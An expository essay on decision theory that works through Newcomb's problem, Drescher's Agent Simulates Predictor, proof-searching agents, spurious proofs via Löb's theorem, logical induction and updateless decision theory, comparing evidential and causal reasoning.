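Realist: Pr(choice and forecast) = Pr(forecast) × Pr(choice)

With an accurate enough predictor, the best strategy is to take one box in Fearful's game and both boxes in Realist's. But the games are incompatible, because Realist's game requires the agent's choice to be independent of the forecast. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice and the agent takes one box with probability 0.5, the agent takes one box 90% of the time when the forecast is one-boxing, rather than the 50% that independence requires. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above 0.5 unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox disappears once someone specifies which game the agent is playing.

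*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* also concludes that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, but it is irrelevant only to the conflict between the games. In another version of the paper, Fearful should take one box provided the predictor is accurate enough.

Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, a predictor with some skill. If the forecast is independent of the choice, the predictor does no better than someone who forecasts without knowing anything about the agent. Two-boxers don't need to assume independence, because a forecast can be correlated with a choice that has no effect on it. A causalist who faces a 90% accurate predictor can agree that people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty.

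Neal's reply seems right. The two sides disagree about causation, yet Wolpert and Benford regard it as an advantage that their solution avoids this controversial concept. The difficulty is clearest in Wolpert and Benford's claim that the paradox would be the same if the predictor ran its algorithm after the agent had chosen. The choice could then influence the prediction, and a causalist would have an ordinary reason to take one box.

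## Agents that can compute the prediction before choosing

In 2010 the AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which having more computing power appears to cost the agent nearly a million dollars. The agent has the predictor's program and can run it to the end before choosing. The predictor has much less computing power and cannot run the agent. It relies instead on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute, so the two do not get caught in an endless loop of simulating each other.

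The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast. It then gives that forecast a probability of 1 whichever act it is considering. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the forecast is, so the agent takes both boxes.

The predictor can work this out without repeating the agent's calculation:

1. The agent will know the forecast before it chooses.
2. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent will know that the opaque box is full and will take both.
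3. If the forecast is two-boxing, the agent will know that the opaque box is empty and will take both.
4. So the agent will take both boxes.

The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly calculates this and gets $1,000. General reasoning of this kind can take far less computation than simulation. Someone who cannot multiply 7,381 by 9,264 in her head can still tell that a calculator will show an even number.

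### What the extra computing power costs

Suppose the predictor is always right, and compare agents that can compute the forecast with agents that cannot.

| | Cannot compute the forecast | Computes the forecast first |
|---|---|---|
| Follows EDT | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 |
| Follows CDT | Takes both, gets $1,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 |

The extra power costs an evidentialist $999,000 and a causalist nothing, since a causalist would take both boxes anyway. Drescher's own target was updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai introduced in 2009. UDT was meant to take one box in Newcomb's problem because it considers both what an answer causes and what follows logically from the agent's program giving that answer. But once the agent has computed the forecast, its answer no longer seems to imply anything about the forecast.

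If the predictor expects the agent to compute the forecast and take both boxes, it leaves the opaque box empty, and the box stays empty even if the agent changes its plans and never does the computation. The agent loses the million because it is predictably the kind of agent that runs the calculation and acts on the result, not because it actually runs it. A differently designed agent would have led the predictor to a different forecast.

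Wells's evidentialist, who would pay up to $799,000 not to look into the box, is in a similar position. That is her limit when the predictor is right 90% of the time, and it rises to $999,000 if the predictor is always right. But she has to open her eyes to learn what is in the box, whereas an agent in Drescher's problem needs no new observation because it already has all the facts that imply the forecast. An ideal agent, which knows every consequence of its beliefs, could not avoid knowing the forecast.

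### Two programs that search for proofs

In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev restated Drescher's problem as one about programs that search for mathematical proofs. Later work found that the result depends on which program has the stronger axioms and which can search further.

The examples use two sets of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set for whole numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is strong enough for nearly all of modern mathematics. ZFC proves everything PA proves about whole numbers, and also that PA is *sound*, meaning that PA proves only true statements about them. Kurt Gödel proved that PA cannot prove its own consistency, and PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent either.

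The agent considers the possible payoffs from highest to lowest: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. For each payoff, it looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to that amount, and it performs the act in the first such proof it finds. If it finds none, it takes both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a procedure of this type as a partial formalization of UDT.

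Choosing this way can go wrong because, in logic, the statement "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,001,000" is true whenever the agent does not take one box. An agent that proved it would not take one box could therefore prove the same statement with any amount of money in it. Soares and Fallenstein show that this can mislead the procedure when it evaluates another program. If that program always chooses the option "Low", the procedure might conclude that "Medium" would have given the program the best possible outcome.

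The procedure is safer when an agent uses it to evaluate itself. Suppose the agent proved that it would not take one box, and derived from this that one-boxing pays $1,001,000. It would then take one box, so it would have proved something false. If its axioms are sound, it can never find such a proof before it acts.

Both examples rest on a lemma. Take any program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that the program finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

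the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1

The "if" part holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound. The "only if" part holds because the program stops, so a complete record of its run amounts to a proof in PA of what it returns. For a limit of a million steps, that record could have about a million entries. The ZFC proof only has to show that such a record exists, and its length grows roughly with the number of digits in N.

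In the first example, the agent has stronger axioms, but the predictor can search further. The agent searches only ZFC proofs up to some length. The predictor searches PA proofs of any length until it finds a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that the agent takes both. It fills the opaque box if the proof shows that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

By the lemma, the agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it does, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Unless ZFC is inconsistent, the agent cannot find a proof that either act pays $1,001,000, or that two-boxing pays $1,000,000. The first proof it finds therefore shows that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and it takes one box. Because the agent's search is limited, PA can prove that it takes one box, and the predictor finds this proof and fills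 the box.

This agent gets the million without knowing the forecast in advance. It proves only that the forecast will match its choice, whichever choice it makes. An evidentialist with this proof would also take one box, because the proof amounts to an accuracy R of 1. A causalist with the same proof would still take both boxes, because the choice does not cause the forecast, even if the two are certain to match.

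The second example swaps the two methods. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length and leaves the box empty if it finds no proof about the agent's choice. The agent searches all the proofs in PA. Since there are infinitely many, it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a search will ever succeed.

The lemma now applies to the predictor, whose search is limited. Whatever the forecast is, PA proves that it is the forecast, and there are two possibilities:

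- If the forecast is one-boxing, PA proves that the opaque box is full, and so that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof at the first stage of its search and takes both boxes.
- If the forecast is two-boxing, PA proves that the opaque box is empty, and so that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. There is no proof of anything better, so the agent again takes both boxes.

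This argument is short, and every step of it holds in ZFC. The predictor finds it, forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

| | Stronger axioms for the agent | Stronger axioms for the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's search | ZFC proofs up to a limit | All PA proofs |
| Predictor's search | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a limit |
| What the agent proves before choosing | That the forecast will match its choice | What the forecast is |
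| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent follows the same procedure in both columns, and the predictor is right in both. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second Level Oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, obtains the same two results when both sides are far more powerful programs that can search through infinitely many proofs. The side with more computing power adds to PA every true statement that a checkable property holds for all whole numbers. For example, "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is one of its axioms if true. The side with ZFC still has the advantage that it can prove the other side makes no mistakes. The problem therefore does not come from a particular limit on proof length.

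### A game in which the weaker player gains

In Drescher's problem, the predictor has no stake in whether it leaves the box empty. Soares and Fallenstein describe a bargaining game in which the weaker player profits from being easy to simulate. A human and a powerful computer program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

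The program follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. The human does not know how the program works but has heard that it is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the program will predict this and write 1, since any larger number would leave it with nothing. She writes 9, the program writes 1, and she gets nine times as much as her more capable opponent. Writing 10 would be riskier, because the program would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to choose 0.

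Soares and Fallenstein attribute the game to Slepnev. In a reply to the online question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Dai wrote that he could not find the game in the work they cite and that, as far as he knew, he had devised it himself. He also believed that Drescher had distilled Agent Simulates Predictor from it.

The number game is a harder case for CDT than Drescher's problem. If two players cannot simulate each other and both expect an even split, each writes 5 and gets $5. A causalist accepts this result because 5 is the best response to 5. But if she could simulate her human opponent, and the human knew it, the human could write 9. She would then treat the 9 as fixed and write 1, getting $4 less than she would without the simulation. An evidentialist would lose the same amount, since both theories recommend the best response to a number the agent already knows.

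A program that always wrote 5, even when it foresaw a 9, would do better against a human who understood this, because she would write 5 too. But against the human in the story, who has heard only that the program is a good predictor and so writes 9, it would forgo the remaining $1 and she would get nothing. If both players used the human's strategy, they would each write 9 and get nothing. The human therefore gains from her weakness only because her opponent adapts to her number while she does not adapt to its.

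Soares and Fallenstein call it "unsatisfactory that increased predictive power can harm an agent". Chris Leong, who posed the question about fairness, replied that dealing with other agents is like this, and noted that in some games players have a reason to eliminate anyone who becomes too rational. The number game partly supports him, because bargainers often do better when they cannot change their offer. But an agent that can always choose to ignore what it knows should be able to avoid some of these losses, and a theory that never recommends ignoring knowledge needs a defense.

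### An agent that cannot check the predictor's reasoning

One defense of the agent in the second proof-search example is that it can prove only what follows from PA, and PA does not prove that ZFC, which the predictor relies on, is consistent. Since ZFC might be inconsistent as far as the agent can prove, it has no proof that the predictor will be right if the agent takes only one box. Perhaps the agent is therefore right to take both.

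This fits the way the agent is built, but it applies less well to EDT, which works with credences. Nearly all mathematicians are confident that ZFC is consistent without having proved it. Suppose an evidentialist is 99.9% sure that the forecast will match her choice. Before she computes the forecast, one-boxing has an evidential value of $999,000 and two-boxing $2,000, so being unable to prove that the predictor is reliable gives her no reason to take both boxes.

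Once an agent computes the prediction and finds that the opaque box is empty, her confidence in the predictor no longer gives her a reason to one-box. Taking only the opaque box would be evidence that the predictor had made a mistake, perhaps because ZFC is inconsistent, rather than evidence that the box was full.

Stronger axioms would not help an agent that computes the forecast first. Suppose the agent in the second example kept its unlimited search and also had axioms from which it could prove that ZFC is sound. It would still learn whether the opaque box was full, and it would take both boxes either way. The predictor might now be unable to prove this, because ZFC does not prove that the agent's new axioms are sound. But the predictor leaves the box empty when it finds no proof, so the agent would again get $1,000.

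The agent in the first example needed its stronger axioms to see that the forecast would match its choice, but it also needed to choose without first computing the forecast. So the missing axioms cannot fully explain the loss. A causalist does not need this defense, because she thinks that two-boxing is correct for both agents and that the first agent was lucky to have a design that predictors reward.

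### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory can do well in every problem, because someone could reward agents that pick whichever option comes first alphabetically and fine all others. The creators of functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, therefore distinguished fair problems from unfair ones. In a fair problem, the payoff may depend on what the agent chooses, or on a prediction of what it chooses, but not on how it arrives at the choice. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor fills the boxes based only on the choice it predicts.

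Leong doubts that Agent Simulates Predictor is a fair problem. Two agents can both take one box and still receive different amounts. One decides quickly, by a simple argument that the predictor can follow, and gets $1,000,000. The other decides after a long calculation that the predictor cannot follow, so the predictor assumes that it will take both boxes, and it gets nothing. Slepnev agreed that the problem does not seem fair "in spirit". He had defined three equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, but none of them covers ordinary programs without oracles, and he left open whether someone could find a better definition.

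Dai objected to setting the problem aside as unfair. He considered a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he thought this one captures something about bargaining. He also saw no reason why a theory must do badly elsewhere to do well here. If one theory handled problems like this and another handled the rest, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faced and then apply the appropriate theory. The combination would itself be a decision theory that did well on both kinds.

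Dai's proposal works only under an extra assumption, that the agent can quickly recognize what kind of problem it faces, by reasoning simple enough for the predictor to anticipate. The predictor has to foresee the result of this reasoning as well as the choice that follows. If recognizing the problem takes more computation than the predictor can follow, the combined agent may take one box and still find it empty.

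Another reply on the same page defends the problem's fairness by supposing that it is repeated many times. If the predictor learns from the agent's behavior in earlier rounds, it will eventually forecast correctly whatever the agent's code looks like, and only the agent's behavior will matter. But repetition changes the problem considerably, and it doesn't show that the single-round version is fair.

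Leong's standard also excludes more than its supporters may want. Neal's statistical predictor fails it, because two people who both take one box can find different amounts if they belong to different categories. Pollock's predictor, which reads a gene, also fails it. If we set aside every problem in which the payoff depends on something other than the choice, few realistic versions of Newcomb's problem will remain.

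In Drescher's problem, an evidentialist with a fast computer leaves with $1,000, while one with a slow computer leaves with $1,000,000. Evidentialists who challenge two-boxers with "Why ain'cha rich?" have little ground to complain about this result. If the fast evidentialist says that she never had a chance at the million, she gives the answer Lewis gave for two-boxers. She could say that her problem penalizes a method and the causalist's penalizes a choice. But the predictor left her box empty because it correctly foresaw that she would take both, and it leaves the causalist's box empty for the same reason.

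A causalist can recommend taking both boxes whether or not the agent can compute the prediction. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who favors two-boxing, holds that this is rational even if the boxes are transparent and the agent knows that the demon who filled them predicts very well. An agent who has computed the prediction is in effectively the same position as one who can see into the boxes. Schwarz accepts that rational agents will sometimes do worse than irrational ones. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a woman and her clone each spend five years in prison if they are rational, but would have spent only one if they had irrationally stayed silent. On this view, computing the prediction doesn't change what an agent should do, but it lets an evidentialist see that she should take both boxes, as a causalist would have advised from the start.

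### Is the description consistent?

Some readers have suspected a trick in how Drescher tells his story, because it seems to need two assumptions that look incompatible. We assume that the forecast depends on the agent's choice when we work out what the predictor does, but we assume that the forecast stays the same whatever the agent chooses when we work out what the agent does.

The second proof-search example answers this suspicion, because it specifies both programs completely and gives a definite result. The predictor forecasts two-boxing, the agent computes this forecast, and the forecast is correct. The two assumptions are about different things. The forecast depends on the agent's program, which the predictor reasons about, but it does not change while the agent deliberates, because the predictor has already finished.

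The agent does have to consider taking one box, although this cannot happen. In PA it can prove that if it takes one box, it gets nothing, because the opaque box is empty. It cannot prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have foreseen this and filled the box. Someone designing the agent would surely want to use the second statement, because a program that reliably took one box would get the million. But the agent's program is already fixed, and it is not obvious which "if" the agent should use. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that nobody has a satisfactory account of such conditionals, which are about what would follow if a program gave an answer that it does not give.

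CDT holds the contents of the box fixed and compares what each act would cause, so it gives the same verdict as the proof in PA. EDT judges each act by what it would be evidence of, but it cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain it will not perform. If the agent is only nearly certain, EDT can compare the acts, but the known forecast makes one-boxing worth nothing and two-boxing worth $1,000.

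Other agents do make the description of the problem incomplete, if not inconsistent, because the outcome can depend on details of how the predictor works. The diagonal agent computes the forecast and does the opposite. A predictor with sound axioms can never prove what this agent will choose, so the result depends on what the predictor does when it finds no proof. If an agent always does what was forecast, either forecast would come true, and which one the predictor makes may depend on the order in which it searches for proofs.

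A narrower complaint is correct, namely that once the agent has computed the forecast, the accuracy condition fails and the agent no longer faces Newcomb's problem as Neal understands it. EDT and CDT then agree. They disagree about the earlier moment when the agent can compute the forecast but has not yet done so.

### Stopping before the forecast

The agent could decide at that earlier moment not to run the predictor's program. Suppose the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning for 1,000 steps, always correctly reads a decision made within those steps, and leaves the box empty if the agent has not decided by then. The agent can reason for a million steps. After 500, it understands the problem but does not know the prediction.

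An agent that follows EDT expects $1,000,000 if it stops reasoning and takes one box. If it goes on to compute the prediction, it will take both boxes and expects $1,000. An agent that sees this in time will therefore stop, and the predictor will foresee that. Its extra computing power then does not reduce its payoff, because it does not use it. However, the agent must be able to choose what to think about, which the usual formulations of decision theory do not allow for. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure does not allow for it either, since it looks for proofs of better outcomes first and stops only when it finds one.

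A causalist at the same point has no reason to stop calculating, because the contents of the box do not depend on what she calculates and she will take both boxes either way. The predictor foresees this too, and she gets $1,000. Drescher's problem is thus much less of a threat to a bounded evidentialist than to an ideal one. For CDT, it only leads to the same loss as the standard problem.

Stopping in time may be difficult, because the agent must reason long enough to discover that further reasoning would hurt it, but not so long that the predictor gives up. This can be impossible for a program that tries every possible proof in order of length. Suppose the predictor's limit, N, is a random number 100 binary digits long. Any proof about what the predictor does must include those digits, so it is longer than 100 digits. The agent must first try all 2^100 − 1 strings shorter than 100 digits,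 and N is at most 2^100 − 1. The agent therefore reaches the limit before it finds the proof, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

A much larger limit can be easier to deal with. A number such as 10^(10^100) takes only a few symbols to write, so a proof that mentions it can be short, and the agent can find the proof with an enormous number of steps to spare. A less mechanical reasoner would not need to try every string in either case. People usually grasp Newcomb's problem within minutes without listing proofs.

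The agent might also have a chance to prepare before the predictor examines it. A causalist program would then have reason to rewrite itself so that it stopped early and took one box, because the rewriting would cause the predictor to fill the box. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causalist will not rewrite itself if the predictor works from a copy of its original code, made before the rewriting, because it will think that nothing it does now can affect what the predictor finds in that copy. The predictor can infer from the copy that the program will not rewrite itself. An evidentialist program could treat its decision to rewrite itself as evidence that the predictor, studying the same code, will foresee the change.

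None of this helps an agent that has already computed the forecast, perhaps accidentally or unavoidably. To get the million from a predictor that anticipated the computation, the agent would have to know that the box was full and still leave the $1,000 behind. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends that to an agent that acts on everything it knows. The agent would need to follow a policy it had chosen before it knew the result.

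## Choosing while uncertain about the result of a computation

To choose such a policy, the agent needs probabilities for a forecast that it could compute but has not yet computed. The standard rules of probability require the agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows, so it needs weaker rules.

### A market in mathematical claims

The usual argument for following the rules of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that the person will accept but that are certain to lose money overall. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. A bookmaker who has already factored a large number can win money from someone who has not, but this does not make the bettor unreasonable.

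In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a weaker standard called logical induction, under which the agent's probabilities only have to be hard to exploit. The method works like a market. For every mathematical claim there is a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the price of the share is the agent's probability. The traders are programs, each with its own rule for buying and selling. Each round has three steps:

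1. A theorem prover adds newly proved claims to a list.
2. Each trader decides what it would buy or sell at any given prices.
3. The agent finds prices at which the traders' combined purchases could gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

Suppose an agent prices "N is prime" at $0.40 and "N is composite" at $0.70, where N is some large number. Exactly one of these claims is true, so a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.10 in total and pays out only $1. The agent must therefore adjust the prices until they add up to $1.

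Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that no trader with a reasonably fast rule can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Several other guarantees follow. The prices settle toward limits that obey the ordinary rules of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the agent learns to give them high prices as they appear, often long before anyone could prove them. If no fast trader can find a pattern in some remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The agent also learns to predict its own future prices.

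All of these guarantees concern the long run. Any particular price can be badly wrong, and the early prices can be almost anything.

An agent facing Newcomb's problem can include claims about its own program and the predictor's in the same market. Suppose it has reasoned for a while without computing either result, and has reached these prices:

| | Forecast is one box | Forecast is two boxes |
|---|---|---|
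| Agent takes one box | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Agent takes both | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The probability of a full box is 0.49 / 0.50, or 98%, given one-boxing and 2% given two-boxing. The evidential value of one-boxing is $980,000, and that of two-boxing is $21,000. An agent that uses causal decision theory with the same probabilities would take both boxes. Logical induction provides the probabilities that both evidential and causal decision theory need, but it doesn't help to choose between the theories.

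### When an agent knows too much about its own act

EDT cannot evaluate an act that the agent is sure it will not perform. Worse, the agent may arrive at a badly wrong value for the act. Demski and Garrabrant show this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible.

The agent knows its own program, and for a fixed amount of time it searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

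if the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y

An agent choosing between $5 and $10 searches for a proof that it gets x if it takes the $5 and y if it takes the $10, where x is larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof, even though it seems that it never could.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to systems of axioms such as PA. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent can reason as follows:

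1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof and take the $5.
2. It will then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It will not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.

P is therefore provable by Löb's theorem. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof *spurious*. It contains no mistake, since the agent does not take the $10, and more thinking would not help.

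Slepnev's programs are safer from spurious proofs because a proof that overstated an act's payoff would lead them to perform the act, and the actual payoff would then refute the proof. In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof understates an act's value, so the agent never performs the act and the proof is never refuted.

Two simple remedies often fail. One is for the agent to try short proofs first, since it is easy to prove that taking the $10 pays $10. But if someone makes the world's program more complicated without changing what it does, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does. The other is for the agent to allow for some uncertainty about its own hardware. Suppose it would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects the right path to lead to disaster because it associates that path with being damaged, and this may be its only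 reason for going left.

Exploration works better. The designer makes the agent try each act occasionally, at moments the agent cannot predict. Sooner or later it takes the $10 and learns what that act is worth. But in Newcomb's problem, exploration misleads the agent about what its acts are worth if the predictor foresees its usual choice but not its experiments.

| Agent's usual choice | What one-boxing pays | What two-boxing pays |
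|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (as an experiment) |
| Both boxes | $0 (as an experiment) | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both rows, so an agent that uses EDT's formula with probabilities learned this way will take both boxes, as CDT recommends. As Demski explains in *Predictable Exploration*, the agent learns what happens when it takes one box unpredictably, but the predictor rewards agents that take one box predictably. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. The interviewer might overlook a theft that happens only as a rare experiment but would not hire a habitual thief.

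Alex Mennen tried to solve Agent Simulates Predictor without relying on exploration. His agent uses logical probabilities to estimate its expected gain from different amounts of computation, and does so early enough for the predictor to follow. Stopping early and taking one box should then look better to the agent than computing the forecast and taking both.

Mennen conceded, however, that he could not prove that his agent would take one box if the predictor used stronger axioms. The agent would have to evaluate two-boxing while nearly certain that it would not do it. If it did take both boxes, one explanation would be that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including that the agent takes one box, so the predictor might have filled the opaque box. If the agent thinks the opaque box is more than 99.9% likely to be full given that it takes both,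 two-boxing looks better than a guaranteed $1,000,000.

The more the agent trusts itself to take one box when the axioms are consistent, the stronger the evidence from two-boxing that they are inconsistent. Mennen concluded that his algorithm would behave reasonably only if the agent did not trust itself too much, but that this limited trust would be "terrible" for plans in which the agent has to rely on its own later choices. He wanted to replace the conditional probabilities with something closer to a judgment about what would happen, but did not know how to define it.

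### Choosing before learning

In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent evaluates its options without first updating on what it has learned. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. The agent asks what would follow if S returned Y whenever it received X. Any copy of S would return Y too, and so would any other program that is logically equivalent to S. The value of an output is

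value of Y = sum over possible histories of Pr(history, if S returns Y on X) × utility of that history

Here the agent does not set a history's probability to zero just because X rules it out. It can usually ignore such a history, but only because the agent's output makes no difference there. Since a limited agent cannot work out everything that follows from an output, Dai assumed that it had a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies the probabilities, but left open how to build one. Logical induction is a natural candidate for this subroutine.

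Not updating matters in a problem called counterfactual mugging. In Dai's version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying, so EDT and CDT both tell it to refuse. But from the state of information before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

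0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent pays.

Most people find it hard to accept paying $100 because of a coin toss that went the other way, but choosing a policy in advance can also be worthwhile in less strange situations. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. He then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that any hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. On average, this policy costs her 50 cents, whereas never showing her card costs 25 cents.

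An updateless agent still uses information, because its policy can specify different acts for different observations. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colors of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The best policy is to count the balls as they come out and adjust the probabilities, just as an updating agent would.

Dai's first version chose each response separately, so it can choose badly when the best response depends on another response. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent presses a red or green button, forgets which, and then learns that it must press a button again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability r, then green is worth 10 × (1 − r) and red is worth 5 × r, so it will press red whenever r is above two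 thirds. Dai fixed this in 2010 by having the agent choose a whole policy at once.

### An early decision point and a late one

For ordinary observations, the earlier state of information is easy to identify, as with the moment before the coin toss. For mathematical facts it is not, because an ideal agent never had a time before it knew them. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, suggests using an early state of a logical inductor, which is an agent whose probabilities come from logical induction. If the agent has time for n steps of computation, the procedure is:

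1. Run the market for a much shorter time, f(n), such as the logarithm of n.
2. Use the prices at that point to choose the policy with the best expected result. A policy is a rule that takes the later prices as input and gives an act as output.
3. Run the market for all n steps.
4. Do what the policy says, given the final prices.

Suppose the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor has time for a million steps, and the predictor can follow its reasoning for 10,000. After 1,000 steps, the agent has reached the probabilities in the earlier table, which give the forecast a 98% chance of matching its choice. One policy is to take one box whatever the later computation shows, which has an expected value of $980,000. Another is to compute the forecast and then take whatever pays more. That always means taking both boxes, so its expected value is $21,000. The agent adopts the first policy. By step 100,000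 it has run the predictor's program and knows that the opaque box is full, but it still takes only that box and forgoes the $1,000.

If the agent waits until step 100,000 to choose a policy, it already knows the forecast, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000, as in Drescher's original problem. Choosing extremely early is no better. After ten steps, the prices might not yet connect the agent's choice with the forecast, so that each of the four combinations costs 25 cents. One-boxing would then have an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so the agent would again take both boxes.

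| When the agent fixes its policy | What the prices reflect | Choice | Payoff if the predictor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | No connection between choice and forecast | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Step 1,000 | Forecast 98% likely to match the choice | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Step 100,000 | The forecast itself | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The agent can use its remaining steps for other purposes. If it also has to report the predictor's forecast, its policy can be to take one box and then report whatever the later computation shows. Mennen's agent would need changes to do this, because it made a single decision at a single time. He suggested letting it split its output into parts and choose each part separately.

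The result in the middle row depends on using evidential values. A causalist's decision point has to come before the predictor examines her, while an evidentialist's only has to come early in her own reasoning.

### Who fixes the point?

In Demski's proposal, the designer fixes the decision point by choosing the function f. He calls the method "a dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on how to choose f. An earlier decision point lets the agent handle more problems, including those where the critical fact is easy to compute. But the agent then makes important choices with cruder beliefs and takes longer to arrive at sensible policies.

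Replies to Demski's post discuss ways to avoid choosing f by hand. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems of this kind at the very beginning and decide then how to treat them. Demski answered that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognize them. Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier state choose the point. Martín Soto replied that adding layers gives more protection against learning too much, but also gives more power to states with very little information. He argued that no general solution exists, because the agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

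Soto seems right that no choice of f suits every problem, but in Newcomb's problem with very unequal prizes, the early prices only have to make the forecast more than 50.05% likely to match the choice. The decision point also has to come before the agent learns the forecast, and early enough for the predictor to follow the decision. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* argues that an agent that searches for proofs will probably have no suitable point, because by the time it could verify that the predictor's reasoning was sound, the predictor could no longer follow it. An agent that uses logical induction is better placed because it can come to trust stronger axioms without proving them consistent.

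An agent can also decide what to ignore by considering what the predictor takes into account. Demski and colleagues consider a counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the probability of heads and pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and treat the coin as fair.

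In Newcomb's problem, an agent that computes the predictor's forecast should not let it affect its choice if the forecast depends on how the agent would respond to knowing it. If the predictor bases its forecast only on a gene, the forecast does not depend on that response, and the agent gains nothing by ignoring it. So the agent needs to know how the predictor works before the decision point in order to decide what to ignore.

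Never updating also has drawbacks. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski imagines that the mugger returns a week later and asks for money again on the basis of the same coin toss. Given only the agent's original information, the coin is still equally likely to have landed either way, so the updateless agent pays again. It would keep paying every week, even though it has long known how the coin landed.

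*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" cases from "mixed-upside" cases, which call for more compromise. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside because the agent that pays loses money in the actual world. Agent Simulates Predictor is less troubling because the one-boxing agent gets the million. Someone could therefore accept a policy chosen early for Newcomb's problem without agreeing to pay the mugger.

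Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) proposes a compromise between updating and not updating. In its example, an agent does not know whether it ought to value puppies or rainbows, but will soon find out. Under either hypothesis, it ought to value the total number across all possible worlds, including those where the other hypothesis is true. Rainbows are slightly easier to make, so always making rainbows has an expected value of 100, compared with 95 for making whichever turns out to be right. A fully updateless agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that it should value puppies.

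Demski's alternative treats what an updating agent would achieve under each hypothesis as the fallback in a negotiation. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the gains over that fallback. This rules out making only rainbows, which is worth 0 under the puppy hypothesis, where the fallback is 90. Demski thinks the method could also handle uncertainty about the right starting beliefs in general.

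None of this yet amounts to a working theory for agents with unfinished computations. Demski and colleagues reported in 2025 that logical induction does not support a suitable version of UDT, and that the version Demski had built with Soto was "not a very good one". One obstacle is that a policy must specify an action for each possible later set of prices, but a sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any the early market has priced.

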